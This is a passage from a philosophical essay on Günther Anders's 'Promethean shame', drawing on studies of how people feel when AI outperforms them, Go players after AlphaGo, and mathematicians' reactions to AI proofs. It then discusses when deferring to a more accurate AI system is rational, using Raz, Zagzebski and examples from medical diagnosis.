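Horizon's victims had less power than the organisation that accused them. Dawsey accuses Anders of leaving out this kind of fact by blaming mechanisation rather than capitalism. Anders presented his idea as an extension of the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács's theory of reification, but Dawsey asks where this extension leaves the way capital shapes technology to its own needs. He suspects Anders of a "fetishism of technology", that is, of treating machines as the source of a power that belongs to the people who own and direct them.

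He also asks who could resist machines if everyone, workers and owners alike, is ashamed before them. Marxists had expected workers to discover in the factory what they had in common. But Anders called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" and thought that workers longed to overcome their bodies' limits so that they could keep up with production.

In the introduction to his book, Anders replies that the machines themselves now matter more than who makes them or how. He writes that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He also addresses commerce, describing a man at a conference who called him a reactionary because criticism of technology interferes with industry and sales. He argues that people aren't really free to do without a device, because devices depend on one another and giving up one endangers a whole way of life. This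 would still be true if the devices had different owners.

This argument is convincing about the bomb, which would kill shareholders along with everyone else, but less so about obedience at work, where the same machine puts very different pressure on different people. The Post Office could freely question Horizon's figures, but a sub-postmaster who did so risked his livelihood. State ownership didn't protect him, which supports Anders against anyone who blames private profit alone. But Dawsey's wider point about power still holds, because the company had the contract, the records and the right to prosecute.

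The sub-postmasters also fit Anders's argument poorly because they resisted. They found one another, went to court and won.

The sales representative with the daily quota would be a fairer test of the two explanations than the bomb. Dawsey would expect him to start checking the AI's work once his employer dropped the quota or he and his colleagues owned the firm. If Anders is right, the representative would keep accepting whatever the AI produced, because he had already taken the machine's side.

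## What people feel when machines outperform them

If the sales representative keeps accepting the AI's work after his employer drops the quota, he may feel inferior to the AI, or he may just be in the habit. His behaviour doesn't show which, so somebody would have to ask him. Psychologists have asked people how they see themselves after a comparison with AI, but mostly about confidence and anxiety. Go players and mathematicians, whom AI has beaten in public, have also said a good deal about how it felt.

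### Confidence after a comparison

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran eleven experiments with 6,801 people. In each main experiment, participants looked at the same short piece of work, but some believed an AI had made it and others believed another survey participant had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent they thought they could have done better.

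| Work shown | Confidence when labelled AI | Confidence when labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

Reich and Teeny found that people felt more confident when comparing themselves with an AI in every creative task they tested. After reading a story, 23.5 per cent of participants who thought an AI had written it offered to write one themselves, compared with 14.5 per cent of the others. Reich and Teeny attribute this to people's low opinion of AI's creativity. Participants also read a poem by Robert Frost, and they thought less of the writer's ability when they believed the writer was an AI.

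These experiments had no control group that saw neither the AI's work nor the human's, so the difference in confidence may have arisen because the human's work lowered it, not because the AI's raised it. Anders could also object that these participants looked down on the AI, whereas he was writing about machines people look up to. The factual paragraph is a better test of his claim because participants thought the AI and the person wrote that kind of paragraph about equally well. If being made rather than born were superior in itself, people should have felt less confident after seeing the AI's work than after seeing an equally able person's, but their confidence was the same.

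Two further experiments, each with 800 people, come closer to Anders's case. Reich and Teeny described the rival, either an AI or a human, as having more or less emotional depth or authenticity. Participants lost confidence when the rival sounded more gifted, and the drop was much the same for a person as for a machine, which is how ordinary self-doubt works. The result also suggests that people will feel less sure of themselves beside AI as their opinion of its writing improves, which would not by itself support Anders. The experiments ended in February 2025, and people may already think better of AI writing.

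People who are losing to a machine don't necessarily give up. Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand had people take a kind of intelligence test against a fake opponent. A far superior human rival tends to discourage people, but participants did better when they believed a computer was beating them, according to Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test*. Some may have been ashamed and tried harder because of it.

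One result fits fairly well with Anders's view that people who side with machines come to judge human beings by the machines' standards. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which 1,261 participants did a creative task with either an AI or what they took to be a person, then rated somebody else's work. Those who had worked with the AI were harsher, even when they believed the other person would never see the rating, so the AI hadn't simply made them less polite. But they were judging a stranger's work, and a reader who has just finished a good novel may also be hard on the next one. The result would support the inferiority claim only if people became equally harsh about themselves and about human beings in general.

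When people in training compare themselves with AI, they are thinking about their livelihood as well as the task. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China and interviewed 20. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more afraid of losing future jobs to it, and those who were more afraid valued their profession less. The students who compared more often were also keener to learn to use AI, and the keener students valued their profession more. The survey can't establish causation, since students who are already worried about work may start comparing themselves with a chatbot. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who compared their abilities with AI's felt their identity threatened, yet tended to have higher self-esteem.

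### Go after AlphaGo

The students were guessing about their future, but professionals at the board game Go have lived with superior machines for ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and Lee retired in 2019.

Lee has given several reasons for retiring. At the time, Courthouse News reported him as saying that even if he became the number one, he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." In an interview reprinted by The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that losing had felt like his entire world collapsing and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had thought of Go as an art in which players express their personalities. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* that playing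 AlphaGo made him feel alienated, and that learning from AI was like looking at the answer sheet.

The first reason is wounded ambition, and the others are closer to grief. Lee Sedol did show something like shame during his match against AlphaGo. After the third defeat he apologised for disappointing people's expectations and said that he had lost, not humanity. He was ashamed in front of the public and blamed himself as an individual. A man who felt Promethean shame would have said that any human being would have lost, and that this was humiliating.

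Lee also doesn't seem to have concluded that people are inferior in general. In the 2024 interview, he pointed out that humans had invented Go and designed the program that mastered it. Anders thought only a fictional buffoon would take pride in a machine he hadn't built, but Lee had more reason than most people to resent this one. *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told business leaders in July 2026 that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative. He doesn't avoid the machines either. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* describes how, on a hotel stage in March 2026, he asked a startup's AI agent to write a Go program and then played a few moves against it.

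Lee's older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, was also shocked by the match. He went on playing professionally and now trains with AI, as other professionals do, and professional play as a whole has improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It uses KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other superhuman programs appeared.

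To check whether players had just memorised the programs' moves, the researchers looked separately at the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total. Those had improved too, as had moves 21 to 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves improved more than their familiar ones. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the timing is striking after such a long period of little change.

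Anders might be unimpressed that Go players have improved, since the trainee pilot in the centrifuge improves too. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by reproducing a program's suggestions. The world's best player, Shin Jinseo, matches AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because about 40 per cent of all the moves in the study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues matched KataGo's, and players made most of those before KataGo existed. The two figures may not be measured in the same way, but a good player and a good program will often choose the same move. More importantly, Go players train to beat one another at a game people invented, whereas the pilot trains to meet the aircraft's requirements.

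In *Go Lives*, Lantz and the Go teacher Nate Morse discuss three games that Shin Jinseo played against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, an advantage worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, regretted how he had played and said he wanted to show the fans something better. He won the second after playing a notoriously complicated corner sequence that he had memorised with KataGo's help, and he won the third by 11.5 points. He had admitted that the machine was stronger by accepting the handicap before the first move, and any shame he felt about the first game was because of the fans.

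### Mathematicians and the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to get used to being outperformed by machines. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI system Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

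Some mathematicians were excited. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected signed responses to the October release. In it, Tim Santens called the results almost unbelievable and said he had thought one of them was science fiction. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson picked out the result that excited him most. A mathematician writing in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) was "extremely excited" about the future of the field, a month after the same blog published a post titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it" (FLT is Fermat's Last Theorem).

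The same writer thought many colleagues were grieving, and saw denial, anger, bargaining and depression, four of the five stages in Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's model of grief, well represented among mathematicians. This is one person's diagnosis of others, and the writer expected some of them to reject it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Terence Tao as saying that there was something romantic about the heroic age of mathematics, when someone like Andrew Wiles could work alone in an attic for seven years, and that "some things are being lost."

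People were also afraid, though much of their fear concerned the AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) warned that scientific power now lies with AI corporations and called for democratic oversight of them. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede write that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy, and mention the more personal worry that nobody may need human mathematicians any more.

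Pride is harder to find among people who didn't build the systems, but Roman Sauer came close to it. He found that two of OpenAI's solutions to seemingly unrelated problems relied on a trick he had used in his own papers. He called the solutions deeply creative and wrote, "I am stunned." Anders held that people can be proud only of work that bears their traces, and Sauer could see traces of his own work in the solutions.

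None of these mathematicians says they are ashamed, and several accept that the machine is better. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later joked that he had made the proof as long as he could because he finds big numbers hilarious. Alpöge had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a simpler explanation for his good mood than the one Anders could give, that he was joking to hide shame.

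Signed statements are poor evidence of how common shame is, because someone who wants to hide is unlikely to publish one under his own name. The unhappy mathematicians' complaints are more informative. The Association for Human Mathematics objects that the companies put technical validity ahead of clarity, accountability and understanding. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof ought to give people insight and that these proofs don't. Unlike T., the ashamed visitor to the exhibition, who accepted the machines' standards and felt inferior, these critics judge the machine by their own standards and find it inadequate.

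### Ashamed of using AI

Researchers can quite easily detect shame about using AI, which is different from shame at being outperformed by it. In PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Jessica Reif says she became interested in this shame after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI at work. They were worried about how it would look and had no complaint about its output.

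Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 people to test whether employees are right to worry about how others see them when they use AI. The results appear in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), and an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), sets out the main findings. People expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Other participants did rate employees who got help from AI worse on these traits. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were also less likely to hire candidates who did.

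Others have found the same penalty among professionals. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed engineers identical computer code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author 9 per cent less competent, and they were harder on women and older workers. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise the use of AI far more for social tasks, where it suggests that the user doesn't care, than for practical ones such as coding.

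Reif and her colleagues measured the criticism people expected, not shame, but anyone who expects colleagues to think her lazy has an ordinary reason to be ashamed. Suppose a consultant secretly lets a chatbot write her report. She is ashamed before her colleagues because she didn't do the work, while Anders's worker is ashamed before the machine because he was born. She would probably feel better if she learned that the whole office did the same, but T. would get no comfort from knowing that everyone shares the origin he is ashamed of.

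The two feelings should also have opposite effects on behaviour. Promethean shame is supposed to make people defer to machines, but the consultant's shame gives her a reason to use the machine less, as Almog's participants did when they expected a review, or at least to hide that she uses it. Her shame also makes sense only in an office that still respects human effort.

### Nicholas Carr and the suspicion of fraud

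In 2026 Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, connected this everyday shame to Anders's theory in his newsletter *New Cartographies*. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* reprints his passages on Anders, in which Carr calls Anders's description of a man ill at ease before a computing machine one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people confront generative AI.

Carr begins with Hannah Arendt's *homo faber*, the human being as maker, whose tables, cathedrals and poems outlast him and give other people a lasting world to live in. He argues that generative AI is a tool that has itself become a maker, and so takes away the human maker's pride. In Carr's view, anyone who uses it to write or design something will always know that he is a fraud and be ashamed, even if he denies it.

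Carr then extends the shame to people who have never used AI. Since readers can't tell how a book was written, they may suspect any author of using AI, and no author can prove she didn't. He compares the suspicion to smog, which everybody has to breathe. He proposes renaming the human maker *homo fictor*, because *fictor*, Latin for someone who shapes things, is related to a verb that also means to feign.

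Carr's account adds to that of Anders, who focused mostly on people who had no part in making the machines and said little about writers and craftsmen who still made things by themselves. Carr explains how they could lose their pride because of a machine even if they thought it wrote badly, since it is enough that the readers around them know it can write.

Carr's evidence is thin, however, and comes mainly from an article by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, who dreads the day when a reader asks whether she really wrote her books. She was commenting on *Shy Girl*, a novel whose publisher cancelled it over suspicions that AI had written some of the prose. Research supports the more modest part of Carr's claim. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2025) asked people to judge pieces by invented freelance writers. Those who suspected a writer of using AI thought less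 of the writing and were less inclined to hire the writer. Suspicion therefore harms people, presumably including some who didn't use AI.

But neither of the feelings Carr describes is Promethean shame. A man who passes off a chatbot's work as his own has a reason to feel guilty. Bartz fears a false accusation, which might well make her ashamed before her readers rather than before a machine. Her readers would ask whether a machine wrote her book because they want one by a human being. If they ranked machines above people, as T. did, they would mean the question as a compliment.

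Carr also says that people who use AI are ashamed even if they deny it, which makes his claim as hard to refute as Anders's was. He supports it with Anders's remark that people deny the shame because admitting it would make them blush.

### Confidence and pride

People who use AI sometimes overrate what they achieve with it, which suggests that they don't always see themselves as frauds. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants in Marcoccia's film quiz were likewise far more confident with a chatbot that was nearly always wrong than without one. The people in both studies seem to have taken some credit for the machine's work, whether or not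 it was good.

Even briefly seeing work labelled as AI-made can have a similar effect. After Reich and Teeny's participants had seen the cartoon caption, they wrote one of their own. Those who thought an AI had written the first caption rated their own as funnier than the other group rated theirs, at 3.52 out of 7 compared with 3.16. Three judges who didn't know which group had written each caption found no difference and gave both groups about 2.

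Participants did not overrate themselves most on the factual paragraph, where they thought the AI was at least their equal. We would have expected them to if they were overrating themselves to cover up a sense of inferiority.

The people who build the machines have little reason for shame and show little of it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) marked ten years since AlphaGo's victory by recalling that his company had reached the milestone a decade before many experts thought possible. This fits Anders's concession that the few people who really understand a machine can say that "we" made it. Who belongs to that "we" is less clear today. Two organisations behind Lean congratulated Alpöge on "this achievement", while the Association for Human Mathematics says that no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof.

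### Born or made

Reich and Teeny measured confidence, Wang and colleagues measured anxiety about jobs, and Reif and colleagues measured what people thought of those who use AI. None of these studies measured shame at having been born, so participants could have felt what T. was supposed to feel without the researchers finding out.

Some of the results nevertheless bear on the belief behind that shame, that made things rank above born ones. People who hold this belief should value work more when they learn that a machine produced it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice written by ChatGPT. Those who knew its source rated it less effective, less authentic and lower in quality than those who thought an online worker had written it, and they were less inclined to recommend following it. People also rated Frost's poem, the engineers' code and the invented doctors lower when they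 thought a machine was involved, so in these cases, at least, they preferred human origin.

Anders could reply that people disparage the machine because they feel threatened by it. Some probably do, and a researcher could check whether poets mark down AI poems more than plumbers do. But threatened people who insist that human work is better have not sided with the machine. People who prefer human work can also privately envy machines a good deal. Someone can want a human doctor and a handwritten letter and still wish, when he forgets a name, that his memory had been properly designed.

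## When it is right to defer to a better machine

In the fourth section of his essay, Anders calls it undeniable that machines surpass people in strength, speed and precision, and that human thinking compares badly with a computer's. He wrote this in 1956, when computers filled rooms and did little but arithmetic. He even grants that the air force instructor who called the human being a "faulty construction" is right from the machines' point of view, which the instructor has adopted as his own.

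If machines are better at some things, people who follow them may simply be sensible. Philosophers have a theory of when it is sensible to follow someone else's judgment, which they developed for governments and churches before anyone applied it to software.

### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked why anyone should do something just because an authority says so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes his answer, the "normal justification thesis". One person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons he already has by following the first person's directives than by using his own judgment.

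For example, a skier can dig into the snow and judge its layers herself, or she can follow the avalanche bulletin. If she is more likely to avoid avalanches by following the bulletin, she should follow it. A mountain guide who has spent thirty winters on the same slope may not have that reason to defer to it. Authority in Raz's sense therefore varies with the person and the subject.

Raz also held that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. This makes Anders's complaint about the electric brain more exact. A machine that could take only quantities would have left the justice of a war out of its calculation, and with it some of the president's most important reasons. Its answer on whether to go to war would have failed Raz's test even if the calculation had been perfect.

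Raz made an exception for choices that matter more when people make them for themselves. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friends than he would find alone, but it would still be better for him to choose his own.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory from actions to beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues that I should believe what someone else believes if I conscientiously judge that this is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. In a second version of the test, the belief must be more likely to survive my later reflection. She wanted to show that even the teaching authority of the Catholic Church can be compatible with thinking for oneself, because a person who governs herself well will notice when others judge better. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual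 Ethics* (2025) likewise finds no real tension between inquiring for oneself and deferring on matters one can't find out alone.

### Why the verdict replaces one's own reasons

Zagzebski and Raz hold that an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons and is "not simply added to them". In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) quotes Raz's practical argument for this, that people who don't let expert advice pre-empt their own assessment don't benefit from it. If the skier ignores the bulletin whenever she feels sure a slope is safe, it can't protect her when she is wrong. She may also count the same evidence twice, since the forecasters have already considered the wind and fresh snow she is looking at.

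Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays correctly 90 per cent of the time, a doctor does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when the program is right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The program is therefore right in 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79 per cent, of their disagreements. If the doctor takes her own opinion into account when they disagree, she will still choose the program's answer, but she will be about 79 per cent sure of it rather than 90.

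Her opinion is also useful when she and the machine agree, because their shared answer is then right about 95 per cent of the time. If she ignored it, she would be only 90 per cent sure, which could matter if she were deciding whether to operate at once or order another scan. So Raz and Zagzebski are right about which answer she should usually choose, but she should still use her own opinion when deciding how sure to be.

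Sometimes she should overrule the program. If she has seen a rare fracture often enough to be right about it 95 per cent of the time, she will be right in about 68 per cent of her disagreements with the program about it. But she has to recognise these cases, and people often can't. The doctor in the earlier example could have got 94 X-rays right if she had always known when to overrule the program, but without that knowledge she could do no better than the program, which got 85 right.

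In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that a reliable AI system's output should count as one weighty reason alongside the user's own reasons, rather than replace them. He thinks people should defer by default, but reconsider when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when an equally reliable adviser disagrees, or when they have reasons that the system's output probably doesn't reflect.

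This brings Lange closer to Raz than he suggests, because Raz also allowed people to override an authority in clear cases. On an ordinary day, a doctor who followed Raz and one who followed Lange would give the same diagnoses. But Lange's doctor would keep forming her own opinion, which she must do to notice the exceptions.

Other philosophers doubt that "authority" is the right word for a machine. McMyler points out that someone who copies her neighbour's gardening isn't obeying the neighbour, who hasn't told her to do anything. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, and rejects the idea that their accuracy obliges people to rely on them. But people can have good reason to rely on something that isn't an expert, as a parent does when she trusts a thermometer over her own hand to tell whether her child has a fever.

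According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a similar objection to Raz, using the example of a client who may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions but isn't accountable to him if she ignores them. In the same way, a doctor who ought to follow a program owes this to her patient, not to the program. The case for deferring therefore doesn't support the attitude Anders described, in which people treat a machine's abilities as a claim on them.

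### Better at what?

Raz's test has to be applied to a particular machine, task and person, and recent comparisons show why. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge one another. In a simulation, the system and human doctors worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while doctors were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors 47 per cent.

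Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that the doctors in the comparison were generalists, whereas in a hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle such hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. A general practitioner with a baffling case and no specialist to call already has good reason to take such a system's diagnosis very seriously, but a team of specialists would need to see the system compared with similar teams before doing the same.

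The research group Epoch AI got much less flattering results when it tested AI on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standard they expect of human work. The two best models averaged 65 per cent. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a manager couldn't safely let them grade themselves.

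The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI's abilities "jagged" because systems that excel at some difficult tasks fail at others that look simpler. It would therefore be a mistake to accept a model's research plan just because models have proved famous theorems. People make the same mistake with one another when they ask a brilliant surgeon how to invest their savings.

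### Adding a person to the machine

When a person and a machine decide together, the results are often worse than if the better of the two had decided alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to make results worse when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and the results for creating content were more promising.

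Most of those experiments used AI that is now old, but the problem persists. In the 2026 experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who could see an AI's verdict when judging used-car prices scored 13 points lower than the AI would have scored alone.

A person and a machine can do well by dividing the work even when they do badly at deciding together. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose main detection results were published in 2025, used a program to sort mammograms by risk so that radiologists could concentrate on the high-risk ones. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with the program and 5.0 in the comparison group, and the program reduced their reading by 44 per cent.

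### Answers without reasons

A good doctor can explain why she suspects a tumour, whereas a program may give only a diagnosis. Lange thinks this makes deferring to AI riskier than deferring to people. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained answer has no basis for questioning it, and she may assume that such a successful system already accounts for everything she knows.

People can have good grounds for trusting something they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. They knew it relieved pain because they had often seen it do so.

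People can trust a machine's result without understanding it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours. The proof is 166 pages long, and 616,000 lines of Lean code certify it. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly said they had read it all. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that understanding a theory takes more than knowing that the route to it is clear of obstacles.

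Gamburd does not object to machines that help people understand. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI in their work on a related problem, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that work to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can defer to Lean, which checks every step more reliably than a human referee. A mathematician who wants to understand why the equations break down still has to find out, but not knowing why doesn't make it wrong for her to believe the theorem.

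Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so a doctor has to rely on a diagnostic program's past results, which are a good guide only when the new patient resembles the earlier ones. If a man with a fever mentions a recent holiday in Ghana, and nobody entered this into the program, the doctor should consider malaria whatever the program's answer. To see this, she needs to know what information the program had, but not how it works.

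### Shared mistakes

If hospitals all use the same program, they will make the same mistakes. A patient who goes to another hospital for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

Deference can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose seven doctors are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated. Their majority verdict will be right about 87 per cent of the time. If all seven defer to a program that is right 85 per cent of the time, each doctor improves by 15 points, but the majority's accuracy falls to 85 per cent.

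In practice, hospitals can't spare seven doctors to read each wrist X-ray, and doctors' errors are never fully independent, because doctors attend similar medical schools and miss the same faint fractures. The program will therefore often be the better choice. But the example gives hospitals a reason to use different programs and to have doctors read some X-rays without one, so that someone can notice a shared mistake.

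Shared mistakes are also easier to correct once somebody finds them, because engineers can repair one program faster than a medical school can retrain thousands of doctors. For this to work, users have to be able to compare their experiences, as the sub-postmasters eventually did with Horizon.

### Who is responsible

A doctor who harms a patient can't blame the program she relied on. Some critics conclude that she shouldn't defer to it, because nobody can hand responsibility to a machine.

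But she can rely on someone else's answer without giving up responsibility for what she does with it. A surgeon who relies on a laboratory to identify a patient's blood group is still responsible for the operation. If she follows a program, she has to answer for trusting it with this kind of case and for ignoring any signs that something was wrong. Lange adds that a person should stay in charge because somebody has to notice when one of his four exceptions applies.

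This reason fails if the person has no real chance to notice anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist ten seconds to check a program's reading of each X-ray, then disciplines her for every error she misses. Forbidding her to defer to the program wouldn't give her any more time. Most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set that pace, and they may have kept her there mainly to have somebody to blame.

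### Skills that fade

People who defer to a machine may lose the skill that made them its equal, and they would then become inferior to it because they had deferred. This is the most serious objection to deference for Anders's subject, Promethean shame.

A study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer, suggests that doctors can lose skill quickly once they start using AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published results from four Polish clinics that had started to use AI for some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

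The researchers did not assign these periods at random. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found growths in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. Differences in the patients or the workload may therefore explain some or all of the decline.

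If skills do fade, Raz's test has a weakness, because it compares people and machines only as they are today. Suppose a doctor finds 90 per cent of growths and a program finds 85 per cent. Under the test she should rely on her own judgment, but she starts to follow the program because it is less tiring. Two years later she finds only 80 per cent alone, so under the test she should now defer, although the program hasn't improved. Anyone who uses the test to plan a career or run a hospital also has to consider how deferring will affect people's skills.

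Losing a skill isn't always a misfortune. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. A skill is worth keeping if people will need it when the machine fails, or to notice that it has failed. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation.

How people use a machine also matters. Professional Go players have improved since they began training with superhuman programs, but they still have to play their matches without them. Colonoscopists could likewise do some examinations without AI and record how many growths they find.

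### Explaining one's own paper

Theoretical computer scientists have begun testing a rule to protect human understanding. STOC, one of their leading conferences, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining it. Authors may use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

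Gamburd's history of mathematics helps explain the rule. Publishing a proof used to announce a result, identify who had found it, and show that they understood it. Nobody had to separate these functions as long as only someone who understood a deep theorem could prove it. AI can now produce a proof without anyone understanding it, so the committee asks authors to show separately that they do.

The rule won't catch everyone. An author could learn a script that an AI wrote for her, or explain a proof's outline clearly without being able to repair a mistake in it. The rule might also keep out a true theorem that nobody can yet explain. A conference can reasonably accept that loss, since people attend to learn from one another. It would be much harder to defend a hospital that rejected a correct diagnosis because none of its doctors could explain it.

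### Being less capable and being worth less

A doctor who believes that a program reads X-rays better than she does may be right. To conclude that she is worth less than the program, she would also have to believe that a person's worth depends on how well they do such tasks. Anders accepted the instructor's facts, but objected to people who no longer judge themselves by their own standards.

Hardly anyone accepts that belief when only human beings are involved. A hospital's best radiologist has no greater right to a place in a lifeboat than its porter, and a newborn baby, who can't do anything useful, usually goes first. Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which something equivalent can replace, and persons, who have a dignity above any price. A program can lower the price of a translator's work, and she may then have trouble paying her rent, but that doesn't mean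 she matters less.

Kant based human dignity on the capacity to reason and act morally, so a machine that reasons better than people do might seem to deserve more respect than they do. The political philosopher John Rawls suggested an answer when he discussed what makes people equal. Points inside a circle are all equally inside it, however far they are from the centre. In the same way, he thought, everyone who has the capacity for a sense of justice to a certain minimum degree is entitled to equal justice, and a greater capacity doesn't entitle anyone to more. If a machine ever met that minimum, people would not lose their own entitlement.

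Someone who thinks worth comes in degrees would also have to rank people by ability, and accept that she is worth less than a cleverer neighbour as well as a computer.

Being outperformed can still hurt people who separate ability from worth. Lee Sedol doesn't seem to have thought people worthless beside AlphaGo, but he still lost his enjoyment of Go.
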